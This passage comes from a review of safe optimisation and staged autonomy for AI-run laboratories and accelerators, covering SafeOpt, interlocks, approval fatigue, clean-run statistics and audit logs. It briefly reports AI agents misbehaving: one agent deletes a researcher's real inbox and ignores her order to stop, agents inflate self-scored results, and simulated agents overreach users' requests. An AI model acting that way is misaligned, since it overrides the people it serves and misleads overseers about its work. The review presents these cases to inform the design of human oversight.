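The length scale matters even more than β. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, start with a model that treats every untried setting as unsafe. For the pump, the model could begin by predicting 100 ± 50 kPa at every percentage. Suppose the first measurement, at 10% thickener, is 40 kPa, with negligible sensor noise. At a distance of d percentage points from it, a common type of Gaussian process predicts

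mean = 100 − 60k and standard deviation = 50 × √(1 − k²), with k = exp(−d² ÷ 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is the length scale. With β = 3, the rule allows a step of up to 0.39ℓ. If ℓ is 5 percentage points, the planner may go to about 11.9% thickener, measure again and continue from there. If somebody has set ℓ to 20, the planner may jump straight to 17.7%. A mixture that sets at 15% would block the tube on the second experiment, and the software would have followed its rule correctly.

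Kirschner and colleagues illustrate the same failure with an artificial example. With length scales of 0.1 and 0.2 (as fractions of the allowed range), the predicted safe region grew gradually as measurements came in. With a length scale of 0.5, the first predicted safe region was wrong, and the planner chose an unsafe point. They recommend plotting the predicted safe region after the first measurement, so that someone who knows the machine can judge whether it is too large.

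### SafeOpt step by step

SafeOpt is the algorithm on which most later methods build. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, developed it for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal injuries, where a bad choice would be painful. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied it to flying robots, starting from controller settings already known to be safe. For the pump, it would work like this:

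1. People supply at least one setting that they know is safe, such as 10% thickener.
2. The model calculates the highest and lowest plausible pressure for every setting.
3. The software enlarges the safe set. A new setting qualifies if the highest plausible pressure at a safe setting, plus the steepest possible slope times the distance, stays within the limit. If the pressure at 10% is at most 50 kPa and cannot rise by more than 20 kPa per percentage point, every setting up to 12.5% qualifies.
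4. Within the safe set, the software marks the settings that could still turn out to be the best, and those whose measurement could enlarge the safe set further.
5. The planner runs the most uncertain of the marked settings and returns to step 2. It can stop when the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability the user chooses in advance, every experiment in the campaign is safe and the search finds nearly the best setting that it can reach safely. The proof assumes that:

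- the starting setting really is safe;
- the user knows the steepest possible slope;
- the measurement noise has a known maximum and no systematic error;
- the user knows an upper bound on the function's complexity, a number that grows as the curve becomes larger or more jagged;
- the relation between setting and result stays the same throughout the campaign.

The original formula for β is also too cautious to use. It makes the multiplier the square root of

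2B + 300γ × (log(t ÷ δ))³,

where B is the complexity bound, γ measures how much t experiments can reveal, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Even with B and γ set to 1, the tenth experiment at a 1% failure chance would need a margin of more than 300 standard deviations. The safe set would probably never grow. Programmers therefore replaced the formula with a fixed β of 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of had used a shortcut like this, which cancels the guarantee.

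### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

Fiedler and colleagues tested how much this matters by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function of known complexity. They used a newer formula for β, which gives much smaller margins than the original, and set the permitted chance of failure to 1%.

| Choice of β | Runs with at least one unsafe experiment |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Newer formula, with a complexity bound one quarter of the true value | 1,338 |
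| Newer formula, with the true complexity | 0 |

All three rows come from one function with a single setting, so the percentages would differ for other functions or settings. In a related test on 100 functions, the uncertainty band for β = 2 failed to contain the true curve in 27% of cases on average, but the rate varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one function. The zero in the last row depends on information that a laboratory doesn't have. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways to describe this kind of complexity and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a usable number. Choosing a very high bound to be safe can stop the search.

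Their alternative, called LoSBO, leaves the Gaussian process out of the safety rule. A new setting is safe if

measured value + largest possible noise + steepest slope × distance ≤ limit.

With a reading of 40 kPa, noise of at most 5 kPa and a slope of at most 20 kPa per percentage point, the planner may move up to 2.75 percentage points. It still uses the Gaussian process to choose among the safe settings, so a bad model wastes experiments but doesn't make them unsafe. The drawback is that there is no proof that LoSBO will eventually explore every setting it can safely reach, although it performed well in simulations.

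*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the steepest slope and the largest noise are also unknown in practice. It estimates the complexity from the measurements and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. *PACSBO* (2024) also does not require the bound in advance. Users no longer have to guess the bound, but the estimate comes from the region the planner has already visited. If a mixture thickens gradually up to 14% and sets at 15%, measurements up to 14% give little sign that it will set.

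For a laboratory, a maximum slope is usually the better basis, because a chemist can discuss whether 20 kPa per percentage point is plausible and choose a pessimistic value. If the change is abrupt, as when a mixture solidifies all at once, there is no useful maximum slope and none of these methods is reliable.

### Tests on two accelerators in Switzerland

Particle accelerators are a good test of safe optimisation because they have many settings, respond quickly and already have interlocks that stop the beam. The Paul Scherrer Institute runs SwissFEL, an X-ray laser driven by an electron beam, and a high-intensity proton accelerator.

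SafeOpt needs a list of every possible combination of settings, which becomes impossible when there are many settings. Ten values for each of 16 magnets would make 10¹⁶ combinations. Kirschner and colleagues instead search along one line at a time. Their main method measures a few points close to the best known combination, estimates which direction improves the result, and explores safely along that direction. A variant adjusts one setting at a time.

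*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019), from the same group, describes the first tests at SwissFEL, which tuned between 5 and 40 settings. After 600 steps, in about 15 minutes, the method produced a higher pulse energy than the experts' previous settings. The monitors that detect lost electrons were unavailable, so the tests used a minimum pulse energy as the safety limit. The method stayed above this minimum, but falling below it would have disturbed the laser's users without damaging anything.

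In later, more demanding tests on the proton accelerator, Kirschner and colleagues tried to reduce beam losses around the machine without crossing any of 224 limits, mostly on lost particles and on currents and temperatures in the parts that trim the beam. Where a signal had a warning level below its interlock level, they used the warning level as the limit.

The researchers began at low intensity, about a twentieth of the production current, with five magnets deliberately set badly. They compared safe versions of their method with a version without safety limits and two standard search methods. Nelder–Mead, a simple search that many accelerator operators use, broke limits at steps 2 to 4 and stopped the beam at step 12. The version without limits stopped it at step 19. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, broke a limit once without triggering an interlock. The safe versions never stopped the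 beam, and they reached the same low losses as CMA-ES.

At full intensity, with 16 magnets, CMA-ES triggered an interlock and ended after 50 steps. The safe variant that adjusts one magnet at a time also triggered an interlock, after 110 steps. The main method completed two runs without an interruption.

The safe variant's failure is the most useful result for others building similar systems. To save computing time, the researchers had combined the 224 limits into one by taking whichever signal was closest to its limit. As a magnet changes, a different monitor can suddenly become the closest, which puts a kink in a curve that the model assumes is smooth. They had also used no safety margin, so noise in a single monitor may have been enough to cause the failure. Kirschner and colleagues now recommend a margin of 10%, and their low-intensity experiment used more cautious settings than the one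 at full intensity. Two successful runs with the older settings are weak evidence that the method is safe at full intensity.

They also used β = 1 throughout. In the pump example, β = 1 would allow the setting with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, which β = 3 excludes. Their results therefore support careful exploration backed up by an interlock, but not SafeOpt's mathematical guarantee.

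The safety calculation took about 1.5 seconds per step, compared with 0.01 seconds for the version without safety limits. Restricting each step to 10% of the allowed range recovered some of that time. Without this restriction, the optimisation took about 1.5 times as long because the machine's feedback systems needed longer to settle after large changes.

In another SwissFEL experiment, the researchers tuned the beam's path in the section that produces X-rays. The paper's text puts the number of settings at 10, but a figure caption puts it at 24. All three methods reached a similar pulse intensity and none caused a measurable loss, so this experiment provides little evidence about safety. Small steps did benefit people using the beam, because the intensity often dropped during the search when the steps were unrestricted.

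### Small steps on newer accelerator projects

The problem is harder at SuperKEKB, a collider in Japan, because its best settings drift within a few hours. A region that was safe in the morning may be unsafe by the afternoon, which violates SafeOpt's assumption of a fixed relation between settings and outcomes. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (Kato and Mitsuka, 2025) describes a tool that searches only a small region around the current settings, where operators know from experience that the beam does not fail suddenly, instead of learning a safety limit. The tool then moves the region to the best point found and repeats the search. It adjusts the magnets in tiny increments.

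The tool adjusted three settings that control how new particles enter the ring. Each run took 27 to 40 minutes and tested 10 starting points and 30 points chosen by the tool. No run triggered a beam abort during 12 measurement days on the two rings. On six of those days, the share of particles successfully injected rose by more than random variation could easily explain. On one of those six, it rose from 54.5% to 68.4%, which allowed a record beam current in one ring.

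Twelve days without an abort don't rule out an abort on about one day in five. The tool's safety also depends on the operators choosing the region well, and it had only three settings to explore. Still, this may be the easiest approach for a new laboratory to copy, because it doesn't require estimating a curve's complexity.

*Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the number of settings the planner has to explore. At TRIUMF, a Canadian accelerator centre, a digital twin calculates the settings that focus the beam, and Bayesian optimisation handles only the steering. The control system limits each device's range and speed of change, and interlocks respond to lost beam. In three experiments, this method needed a quarter to a sixth as many steps as optimising everything together, and average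 transmission finished in the mid- to high-90% range. The safety gain is indirect, because taking fewer steps gives the planner fewer chances to cross a limit.

Leon and colleagues at Los Alamos start with Bayesian optimisation and then switch to extremum seeking, which makes small, continuous adjustments and can keep up as the machine drifts. In tests on the real accelerator, this approach reduced losses at the end of the line by about 25%.

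### Planners that learn by failing

Chemists often cannot use any of these methods, because failures give no measurable warning. If a robot records only whether a needle clogged, ten successful runs do not show how close the needle will come to clogging on the eleventh. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), a review of work on materials such as gels and polymers, lists clogged dispensers, mixtures that separate and gels that set too early among the most common problems. According to the review, such limits are only partly observable, and only through failures.

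The planner can learn from those failures instead. The simplest way is to give a failed experiment a very bad score. Atlas' *Optimization with a priori unknown constraints* describes this as the default for its planning software. However, this approach confuses whether an experiment can be run with how good its result would be. For example, a mixture with excellent chemistry may clog the needle, and its bad score then lowers the predicted quality of similar mixtures that might flow.

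*Anubis* (Hickman, Tom et al., 2025) studies planners that handle unknown limits of this kind, and its methods are available in Atlas. These planners generally use one model to predict the quality of the result and another to predict the probability that the experiment works. One common scoring rule multiplies the expected improvement by that probability. Suppose mixture A has an expected improvement of 10 but a 50% chance of clogging, and mixture B has an expected improvement of 4 and a 5% chance of clogging. The scores are 5.0 and 3.8, so the planner chooses A, whereas a safe planner would reject A because of the clogging risk.

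That is a sensible choice when a failure costs one vial and ten minutes, and an unacceptable one when it costs a detector. The same event can belong in either group. A gel that sets in an open vial ruins a sample, but in a pumped tube it can build up pressure until a fitting bursts. So the laboratory has to judge the consequence at its own equipment, and whether a sensor can detect it coming:

| Worst result of crossing the limit | Measurable warning? | Suitable method |
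|---|---|---|
| A clogged vial or a failed synthesis | Usually not | Learning from failures, with a maximum number allowed |
| An interrupted beam and a restart | Yes | Safe optimisation with a margin and small steps, backed by an interlock |
| A damaged detector or a burst vessel | Yes | The same, but only where an independent interlock can act in time |
| A damaged detector or a burst vessel | No | No exploration by the planner until people have found a safe range another way |

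Another way to avoid crossing an unknown limit could be to test a replica or a much smaller sample, or to use a weaker beam. Kirschner and colleagues began at low intensity for this reason. A range that is safe at reduced power may not be safe at full power, so the planner should start again from a cautious setting after each increase in power.

An interlock trip can also keep the planner from learning that a setting is unsafe. On the Swiss proton accelerator, the protection system stopped the beam before the software had recorded the harmful value. If the software then discards the run as missing data, the planner may try the same setting again. The software should record the trip as a violation, even without a measured value.

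### Better settings on the far side of a limit

A safe search can miss the best setting. Suppose a mixture flows below 40 °C, sets between 40 and 55 °C, and flows again above 55 °C, where it also gives a better product. A planner that starts at 25 °C and extends its safe set step by step will never get past 40 °C. Sui and colleagues acknowledge this and promise only the best setting that the search can reach from its starting point. If the safe region is U-shaped, SafeOpt can follow the bend, but a method that searches along straight lines may not.

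*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) crosses such gaps with a backup controller. The method was tested on a rotating arm that balances a pole, where the algorithm had to choose two controller parameters. The algorithm first explores the safe region around the start, then learns from which positions a known safe controller can rescue the pole. It tries controllers that might fail only after these two steps, and it switches to the backup as soon as the pole nears the edge of the positions from which it can be rescued.

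The pole never fell, and the algorithm found a second safe region that SafeOpt had missed. The best controller there was only slightly better than the best in the first region, and the search needed 120 experiments before it began to look outside that first region. For comparison, Baumann and colleagues ran a planner that tolerates failures. It found a similar controller after 28 experiments with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 experiments with 7 failures in another. That planner is clearly the better choice for a cheap pendulum, but they note that so many failures would severely damage a more fragile robot.

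A backup works only if it can still undo the problem when the warning comes. Switching to a safer controller can stop a tilting pole from falling, but cooling does not necessarily clear a tube in which a mixture has set. For chemistry, giving the planner a second starting point is more practical. A chemist could prepare one small sample directly at 60 °C, confirm that it flows, and approve that temperature as a separate safe starting point. The pumped system would also need a way to reach 60 °C without passing through the range in which the mixture sets, such as heating the empty tube first and preheating the ingredients separately before they meet.

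## Reducing human supervision in stages

Even with limits, gates and cautious exploration in place, a laboratory must decide how closely people should supervise the planner. Under staged autonomy, the laboratory reduces supervision step by step, justifies each step with evidence, and can reverse it. At first, a person may approve every command. Months or years later, routine experiments may run overnight with nobody in the room.

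### Two ladders with the same numbers

*Safe-SDL* divides the progression toward autonomy into six levels. The intervention times in this table are estimates for a bench like the dosing robot's and do not come from the framework.

| Level | Who approves | Who watches | How soon a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | A person makes every decision, with advice from the AI | The person doing the work | At once |
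| 1, assisted | A person approves each step | The same person | Before the step starts |
| 2, human on the loop | Nobody approves single steps, but an operator can stop them | The operator, continuously | Within seconds |
| 3, bounded autonomy | People approve the operating envelope in advance | Software, with a person on standby | Within minutes |
| 4, supervised autonomy | People approve the envelope and the goals of a long campaign | Software, with periodic checks by a person | Within hours |
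| 5, full autonomy | Nobody | Nobody | No intervention planned |

A person is a safeguard only if they can notice a problem and act before the harm occurs. The reactor in the earlier example, with its heater off and no cooling, took about 12 seconds to warm from 140 °C to its limit of 150 °C. An operator watching the screen at level 2 might start the cooling in time, but a colleague on standby down the corridor could not. Moving from level 2 to level 3 therefore removes a protection, and the laboratory needs an interlock to replace it before the move, even if its record so far is good.

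*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) proposes a different scale, BASE, for large shared facilities such as X-ray and neutron sources. It also runs from 0 to 5, but it ranks systems mainly by who interprets the data. A level 1 system runs a fixed script to the end, even if the sample has degraded. A level 2 system adjusts itself in response to a simple signal, such as the sharpness of the focus. A level 3 system searches the sample for particular features within set operating limits. A level 4 system plans a campaign across several samples, and the operator can veto its larger changes. Before a facility allows level 4, Le Houx wants a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe.

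At level 3, BASE also requires the system to respond to a measurement within about a tenth of the time in which the sample changes. For example, a crack that grows by 1 micrometre per second takes 100 milliseconds to grow 100 nanometres, so to follow it at that resolution, the system has to respond within 10 milliseconds. If the system misses that deadline or the data no longer fit its model, control returns to a person.

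The same level number can mean very different things on the two scales. At *Safe-SDL*'s level 1, a person approves each step, while at BASE level 1 nobody may look at the data until the script has finished. *Safe-SDL* calls level 5 a theoretical endpoint, but Le Houx thinks the A-Lab has already demonstrated it. Students there still answer the laboratory's messages at night. He regards level 5 as an unacceptable risk at a shared facility. A claim of "level 3 autonomy" is therefore meaningful only if it names the scale and, preferably, answers the three questions in the table. King adds that researchers should report autonomy separately from capability, reliability and risk, since a very capable system may work under close supervision for good reasons.

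### Different levels for different operations

A single level for a whole laboratory would be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. The dosing robot could read its thermometers at level 4, because a reading changes nothing. It could run a reaction at level 3 once somebody had measured the reaction's heat. Until then, a person would approve each addition (level 1). Only people would ever change the limits. Duke's trapped-ion gate already makes this kind of distinction by requiring a person's token for only some commands.

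The level also depends on the conditions. A reaction that may run at level 3 during the day should wait until morning if nobody on standby can reach the bench at night. When a procedure combines several operations, it must pause at the operations with the lowest level.

### What a clean record proves

*Safe-SDL* proposes that a system move from level 2 to level 3 after an incident-free history, "typically hundreds of successful operations". Simple arithmetic shows how much such a history proves. If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is

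p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

| Clean runs | Failure rate is probably below | Time needed at 20 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2 days |
| 300 | 1% | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 41 years |

After 300 clean runs, a laboratory knows only that its failure rate is probably below about 1%. At 20 runs a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean a failure about every five days. "Hundreds" of clean runs could mean 200, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 1.5%, or 900, which puts it at 0.33%. Either bound may be good enough when the worst outcome is a lost sample, but not when a vessel could burst. Establishing a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

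The count also depends on how the laboratory defines an operation, which could be one pipetting step or one week-long synthesis. A robot can complete 300 pipetting steps in a morning. The runs also have to be independent. Suppose 300 runs use 30 bottles of reagent, and a bad bottle would spoil all ten runs that draw on it. The record is then closer to 30 trials than to 300, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 1%.

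A laboratory can test its layers of protection separately rather than wait 41 years for evidence about a rare, severe accident. If 300 runs produce no dangerous dosing request, and an interlock then works in 300 deliberate tests, the rate of dangerous requests and the interlock's failure rate are each probably below 1%. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous request would get past the interlock in fewer than one in 10,000 runs. Showing this directly would take 30,000 runs without a failure. The combined claim is slightly less certain than either bound, because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong.

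### New chemistry, new models and new pumps

The bound applies only to runs like those counted. If 2,970 of 3,000 clean runs repeated familiar reactions and 30 involved new ones, the bound is 0.1% for that mix of runs but about 10% for new reactions. Even the 10% bound assumes that the next new reaction resembles the previous 30. It may not, because an optimising planner tends to move towards the limits of workable conditions, so its later experiments may be riskier than its early ones.

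Error-free runs with dyed water show that the robotic arm reaches the flask and the pump delivers the right volume, but they don't show how much heat a reaction will release.

A change to the system restarts the count only for the functions it affects. A new language model restarts it for all the planner's decisions, even if the model has passed its own tests. Test results for an interlock with its own sensor remain valid. A new pump restarts the count for dosing but not for the arm's movements.

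An automatic switch between models is easy to miss. In their recommendations for the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne, Du and colleagues describe software that switches to a backup model when the usual one is unreachable, and they advise that the user should see or approve the switch. The lab should count runs on the backup model separately, because otherwise one model's record would be used to justify trust in another.

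### Moving up and falling back

The laboratory should write its conditions for promotion before it starts counting. A reasonable set for moving an operation from level 2 to level 3 is:

- The number of clean runs supports the failure rate that the laboratory has agreed to accept for the worst likely outcome.
- The runs used the current model, prompt, tools and hardware, and covered the materials that the operation will use.
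- Somebody has deliberately triggered every interlock and safe state that will replace the operator's attention.
- The operator did not have to prevent any harm during the counted runs. A run that a person rescued is a failure, even if it ended well.

In *Safe-SDL*, the system drops automatically to a lower level after an incident or a broken limit. It may advance again only after people have found the root cause and verified the correction. This condition matters because a laboratory that just restarts its count of clean runs after each failure will eventually pass, even if it has become no safer. With a true failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is about 5%, but the chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is about 63%.

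Different events call for different responses:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Damage, a broken physical limit or an attempt to bypass a safeguard | Go to the safe state, then return to level 1 until people have found the cause and tested the correction |
| A rising number of refused commands or operator interventions | Drop one level during a review |
| A new model, tool or piece of hardware | Drop to the level at which the laboratory first tests such a change |
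| A material outside the risk assessment | Hold that experiment for a person, and continue with the others |
| Nobody available on standby | Start no new run that relies on standby |

Handing control back to a person does not by itself make an experiment safe. At BASE level 3 the handover is immediate, but the person may be in another building or asleep. The system therefore has to start cooling a hot reactor before it alerts anyone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal from a field with similar handovers, recommends measuring how long people take to acknowledge the alert and how long until they are competently in control. A laboratory can measure both by running a drill at 2 a.m. with water in the flask instead of reagents.

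### Approving a whole plan at the Advanced Light Source

The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, uses a particle accelerator to supply X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. Its control system has over 230,000 variables, and any interruption of the beam typically delays work by at least 30 minutes. The control room uses an agent built with the Osprey framework (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025).

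An Osprey agent writes a complete plan before it acts, whereas many agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. The plan lists every step with its inputs and outputs, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before any tool runs. The software can pause again before an action with side effects, and it saves its state so work can resume after the operator decides. By default, the agent's code can only read data. At the Advanced Light Source, an operator has to approve everything that writes to the control system, which corresponds roughly to level 1 for writing.

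*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle et al., 2025) reports one representative experiment. A user asked the agent to find the range over which certain magnets had moved in the past three days, sweep each of them through that range and back, and measure the beam's height at 30 points. Preparation took a few minutes, compared with several hours for a person writing the scripts by hand, and the measurement took about an hour. As expected, the beam's height did not depend on the direction of the sweep.

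This shows that the arrangement can work on a live accelerator and save experts' time. It is weak evidence about safety, because the study covers one task and does not report how many plans operators corrected or rejected. *Safe-SDL* also says that Osprey's plans include safety assessments and confidence measures, but neither Osprey paper describes them.

Plan approval is inherently limited because a plan may not contain the actual commands. In this experiment, the agent generated the script that moved the magnets only after it had looked up their range. The separate approval for writing covers that gap. Operators can also switch plan approval on or change the approval settings with a short typed command while the system is running. This is convenient, but it lets somebody change the level of autonomy in a second. A laboratory that copies the design should restrict who can use that command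 and record every use.

### Recommendations from the Advanced Photon Source

Du and colleagues published their recommendations in September 2026, based on agents already working at Argonne's X-ray instruments and accelerator. They treat an agent as a fallible operator and ask for the following protections, whichever model is in use:

- **Exclusive control.** Only one program or person can command an instrument at a time. Agents, control panels and scripts should all use the same lock, which expires if its holder crashes.
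- **Operator override.** An operator can take control back immediately.
- **Rate limits.** The agent can send only approved classes of command, and only so many in a given time.
- **High-level tools.** The agent asks for an image at a location, and tested code moves the motors, opens the shutter and reads the detector in the right order.
- **Confirmation.** A person approves actions that nobody can undo.
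- **Reviewed learning.** An agent may propose a new procedure from its experience, but experts evaluate it and approve a numbered version before other runs use it. They can also restore the old one.

The last item matters for the count of clean runs because an agent that rewrites its own instructions becomes a different system each time it does so. Du and colleagues add that an approval stored in the agent's memory must not authorise a later action.

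With one of their tools, the level of autonomy can rise by accident. The tool passes an agent's commands to the queue that runs an instrument's measurements. The queue rejects commands to move something while a measurement is running, but it cannot detect a person moving a motor through another program. The tool has no approval step because its designers left that to the agent software connected to it. If somebody connects different software that lacks one, the agent's commands move hardware without review, even though the tool itself has not changed.

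Du and colleagues recommend that agents in a wider system linking the facility's services start with read-only access, then propose changes, and only then carry out selected procedures. Osprey is used in a similar way on Argonne's own accelerator. Most of its work there is reading data, such as counting two years of faults in the beam-position monitors. To measure beam quality, the agent selects the settings and runs an existing scan routine rather than writing its own. The software checks permitted changes against a list of channels and a limit for each one, but it does not yet resolve conflicts between two agents trying to use the same part of the accelerator. These engineering recommendations are well founded, but they come without failure rates.

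### When the requests never stop

The safety of Level 1, which looks like the safest arrangement that includes an AI, depends on people reading what they approve. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on each action separately and let through about 40% of these seven.

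A second group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of consequence, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. In this group, 60% of the overreach went ahead, nearly all of it with a participant's approval. A third group relied on a language model to review each action, and the model let through about 46% of the overreach.

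Eighteen requests are unlikely to have tired the participants, so they probably misjudged many of the actions while still alert. They had no professional software background and handled e-mail, travel and purchases. A trained chemist should be better at recognising a wrong dose. Still, approval failed four times in 10 in this study, whereas a safety function at the lowest level of the process-industry standard IEC 61511 may fail at most once in 10 demands. A laboratory should measure how often approval fails in its own work before counting it as a safeguard.

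Evidence about fatigue comes from software work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files and finds that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people prefer to answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect. The reports cover only problems that occurred, so they cannot show how often approval prevented one.

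Level 2 may be even harder on people. The operator has to watch for hours for an event that almost never happens, and *Safe-SDL* warns that a constant stream of data wears down attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that if approval or monitoring has become a formality, the real level of autonomy is higher than the stated one. A laboratory nominally at level 1 is then effectively at level 3, but may lack the interlocks that level 3 requires.

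The same proposal suggests detecting this by tracking how long each approval takes, how often reviewers edit or reject requests, and how well they judge test cases. The test cases are incorrect requests planted among the real ones, and the software blocks them before they have any effect. Suppose one in 1,000 of the planner's requests is dangerous, and the reviewer catches 60% of both planted and real dangerous requests. About one request in 2,500 would then be dangerous and get past the reviewer, which is only a modest improvement.

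*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers, tracking how their acceptance rates change with fatigue, and assigning approval to people who don't benefit from the result. The last is difficult in a small laboratory, where the student waiting for the data is often the only person who understands the experiment.

The most effective remedy is probably to request approval less often and include more information in each request. Software can handle anything with a clear numerical limit, and a person can approve a whole campaign or plan, so only new or irreversible steps need individual requests. Each request should also state the consequence. A chemist can judge the risk from "Add 0.5 mol of reagent; if cooling fails, the flask reaches 53 °C and the limit is 56 °C", but not from `pump.dispense(25)`.

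An instruction in a prompt cannot replace an approval step in the software, because the agent may not follow it. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

People can approve fewer of an agent's commands without having less contact with it. The operator's advice in the trapped-ion study and the training of the microscope agents both improved the work, and neither required a person to approve every command.

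### The records behind a promotion

A count of accidents is too crude a basis for reducing supervision, because a well-protected laboratory may go a long time without one. Near misses, in which a safeguard or luck prevented harm, are more frequent and often have the same causes. Suppose the dosing robot completes 300 runs without a spill or an overheated flask, but its gate refuses 12 commands to dose while the stirrer bar isn't moving. Much of the clean record is then due to the gate. If the gate fails to block one such command in 100, an unstirred dose will happen about once in 2,500 runs.

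Finding such patterns requires a log that distinguishes between kinds of problems. Zhang and colleagues propose linking every observation, request, gate decision, command and reply in one time-stamped record. A reader can then see whether the planner's request was wrong, the gate blocked it or the device failed. They also require reports of manual interventions, which are easy to leave out. If a researcher turns a sample holder by hand and the agent then finishes the task, a log of commands alone would show a success.

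The reasons for a decision have to be recorded as the work happens. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) cite earlier microscopy research in which nobody could fully reconstruct the reasons from the instrument's data afterwards. In their experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory, one scientist guided a team of agents through three sessions with more than 50 active hours, and the software saved every message between them. Language models then audited the record to trace who had proposed, decided and corrected what, and people and models from another company checked the audit. Between 59% and 68% of the error corrections involved more than one participant.

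That share includes cases where agents corrected one another. Before withdrawing the scientist, a laboratory would need to know how many errors only the scientist caught. If there were any, it would first need an automatic check that catches the same kind of error.

The agent must not be able to edit these records or score its own work. Luthra and colleagues cite a study in which agents inflated their results when they could score themselves, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data. *Safe-SDL* recommends digitally signed logs that nobody can change. The file supporting a promotion should contain the versions in use, the number of runs for each type of operation and material, all refusals and interventions, the results of interlock tests and drills, and data on how carefully people reviewed requests. Someone who does not gain from the faster schedule should sign the file.

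Near-miss reports from people need different treatment from the automatic log. *Safe-SDL* advises laboratories to treat them as chances to improve, not occasions for blame. This can conflict with its rule that incidents automatically lower the level of autonomy. If a group loses a month of overnight runs every time someone honestly reports a near miss, people will stop reporting. A voluntarily reported near miss should lead to a review, and only events recorded by the instruments should lower autonomy automatically. The number of reports may also rise after a laboratory starts encouraging them, which does not mean the laboratory has become more dangerous.

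## Weighing the time that checks cost against the damage they prevent

Closer supervision slows a laboratory down, and so does every simulation, gate and approval. Without these checks, work would go faster until something broke. For damaged equipment and lost work, a laboratory can compare the hours the checks take with the hours of repair and repeated work they prevent.

### A simple sum

Suppose a check examines every command before it runs. On average, the time it saves per command is

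hours saved = p·d·L − t − f·r,

where

- p is the chance that a command contains a damaging error,
- d is the share of those errors that the check catches,
- L is the number of hours the laboratory loses to the damage,
- t is the time the check takes,
- f is the false-rejection rate, and
- r is the number of hours it takes to clear one false rejection.

The values here are assumptions. One command in 10,000 would cause damage, and the check catches 80% of these. Damage stops work for 504 hours, or three weeks of round-the-clock operation. The check takes 2 seconds and wrongly rejects one command in 1,000, and each false rejection takes half an hour to clear. Over 10,000 commands, the check saves a net total of about 393 hours. The table shows how this total changes when each assumption varies on its own.

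| Changed assumption | Damage avoided | Checking | False rejections | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 403 h | 5.6 h | 5 h | 393 h |
| Only 1 command in 1,000,000 would cause damage | 4 h | 5.6 h | 5 h | −6.5 h |
| The damage costs half an hour, such as a broken vial | 0.4 h | 5.6 h | 5 h | −10.2 h |
| Each false rejection waits 9 hours for someone to arrive | 403 h | 5.6 h | 90 h | 308 h |
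| The check rejects 1 harmless command in 10 | 403 h | 5.6 h | 500 h | −102 h |

With the other values unchanged, the check breaks even when about one command in 380,000 would cause damage. By the rule for clean records, a laboratory would have to run more than a million commands without a damaging error to show that its planner is that reliable. Few laboratories could therefore prove that a check on an expensive instrument wastes time, though this is much easier to show for a check that only protects vials.

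Results also vary a lot around the average by chance. With the original values, the check catches nothing in about 45% of batches of 10,000 commands. After such a batch, it appears to have wasted more than ten hours, and somebody may be tempted to switch it off.

Each additional check saves less time than the last. If every further check takes the same amount of time and catches half of the remaining errors, the second saves a net total of about 40 hours, the third 15 and the fourth 2. A fifth would take about 4 hours more than it saved.

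False alarms can lead a lab to stop using a check. When Wattoo and colleagues visited the Berlinguette Lab, it had stopped using its safety sensors because of possible malfunctions and frequent false alarms. The trapped-ion gate approved all 631 legitimate scripts, which shows that a low false-alarm rate is possible for routine work.

The loss, L, is hardest to estimate for a false result, because it grows until somebody notices the error. *AEGIS* points out that a run that fails without an error message produces corrupted data, which compounds through later experiments. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) warns that recording a blocked line as a poor result also misleads the optimiser. At 20 experiments a day, an error that goes unnoticed for two weeks could influence 280 later experiments. The correction to the A-Lab's 2023 paper appeared more than two years later, in 2026.

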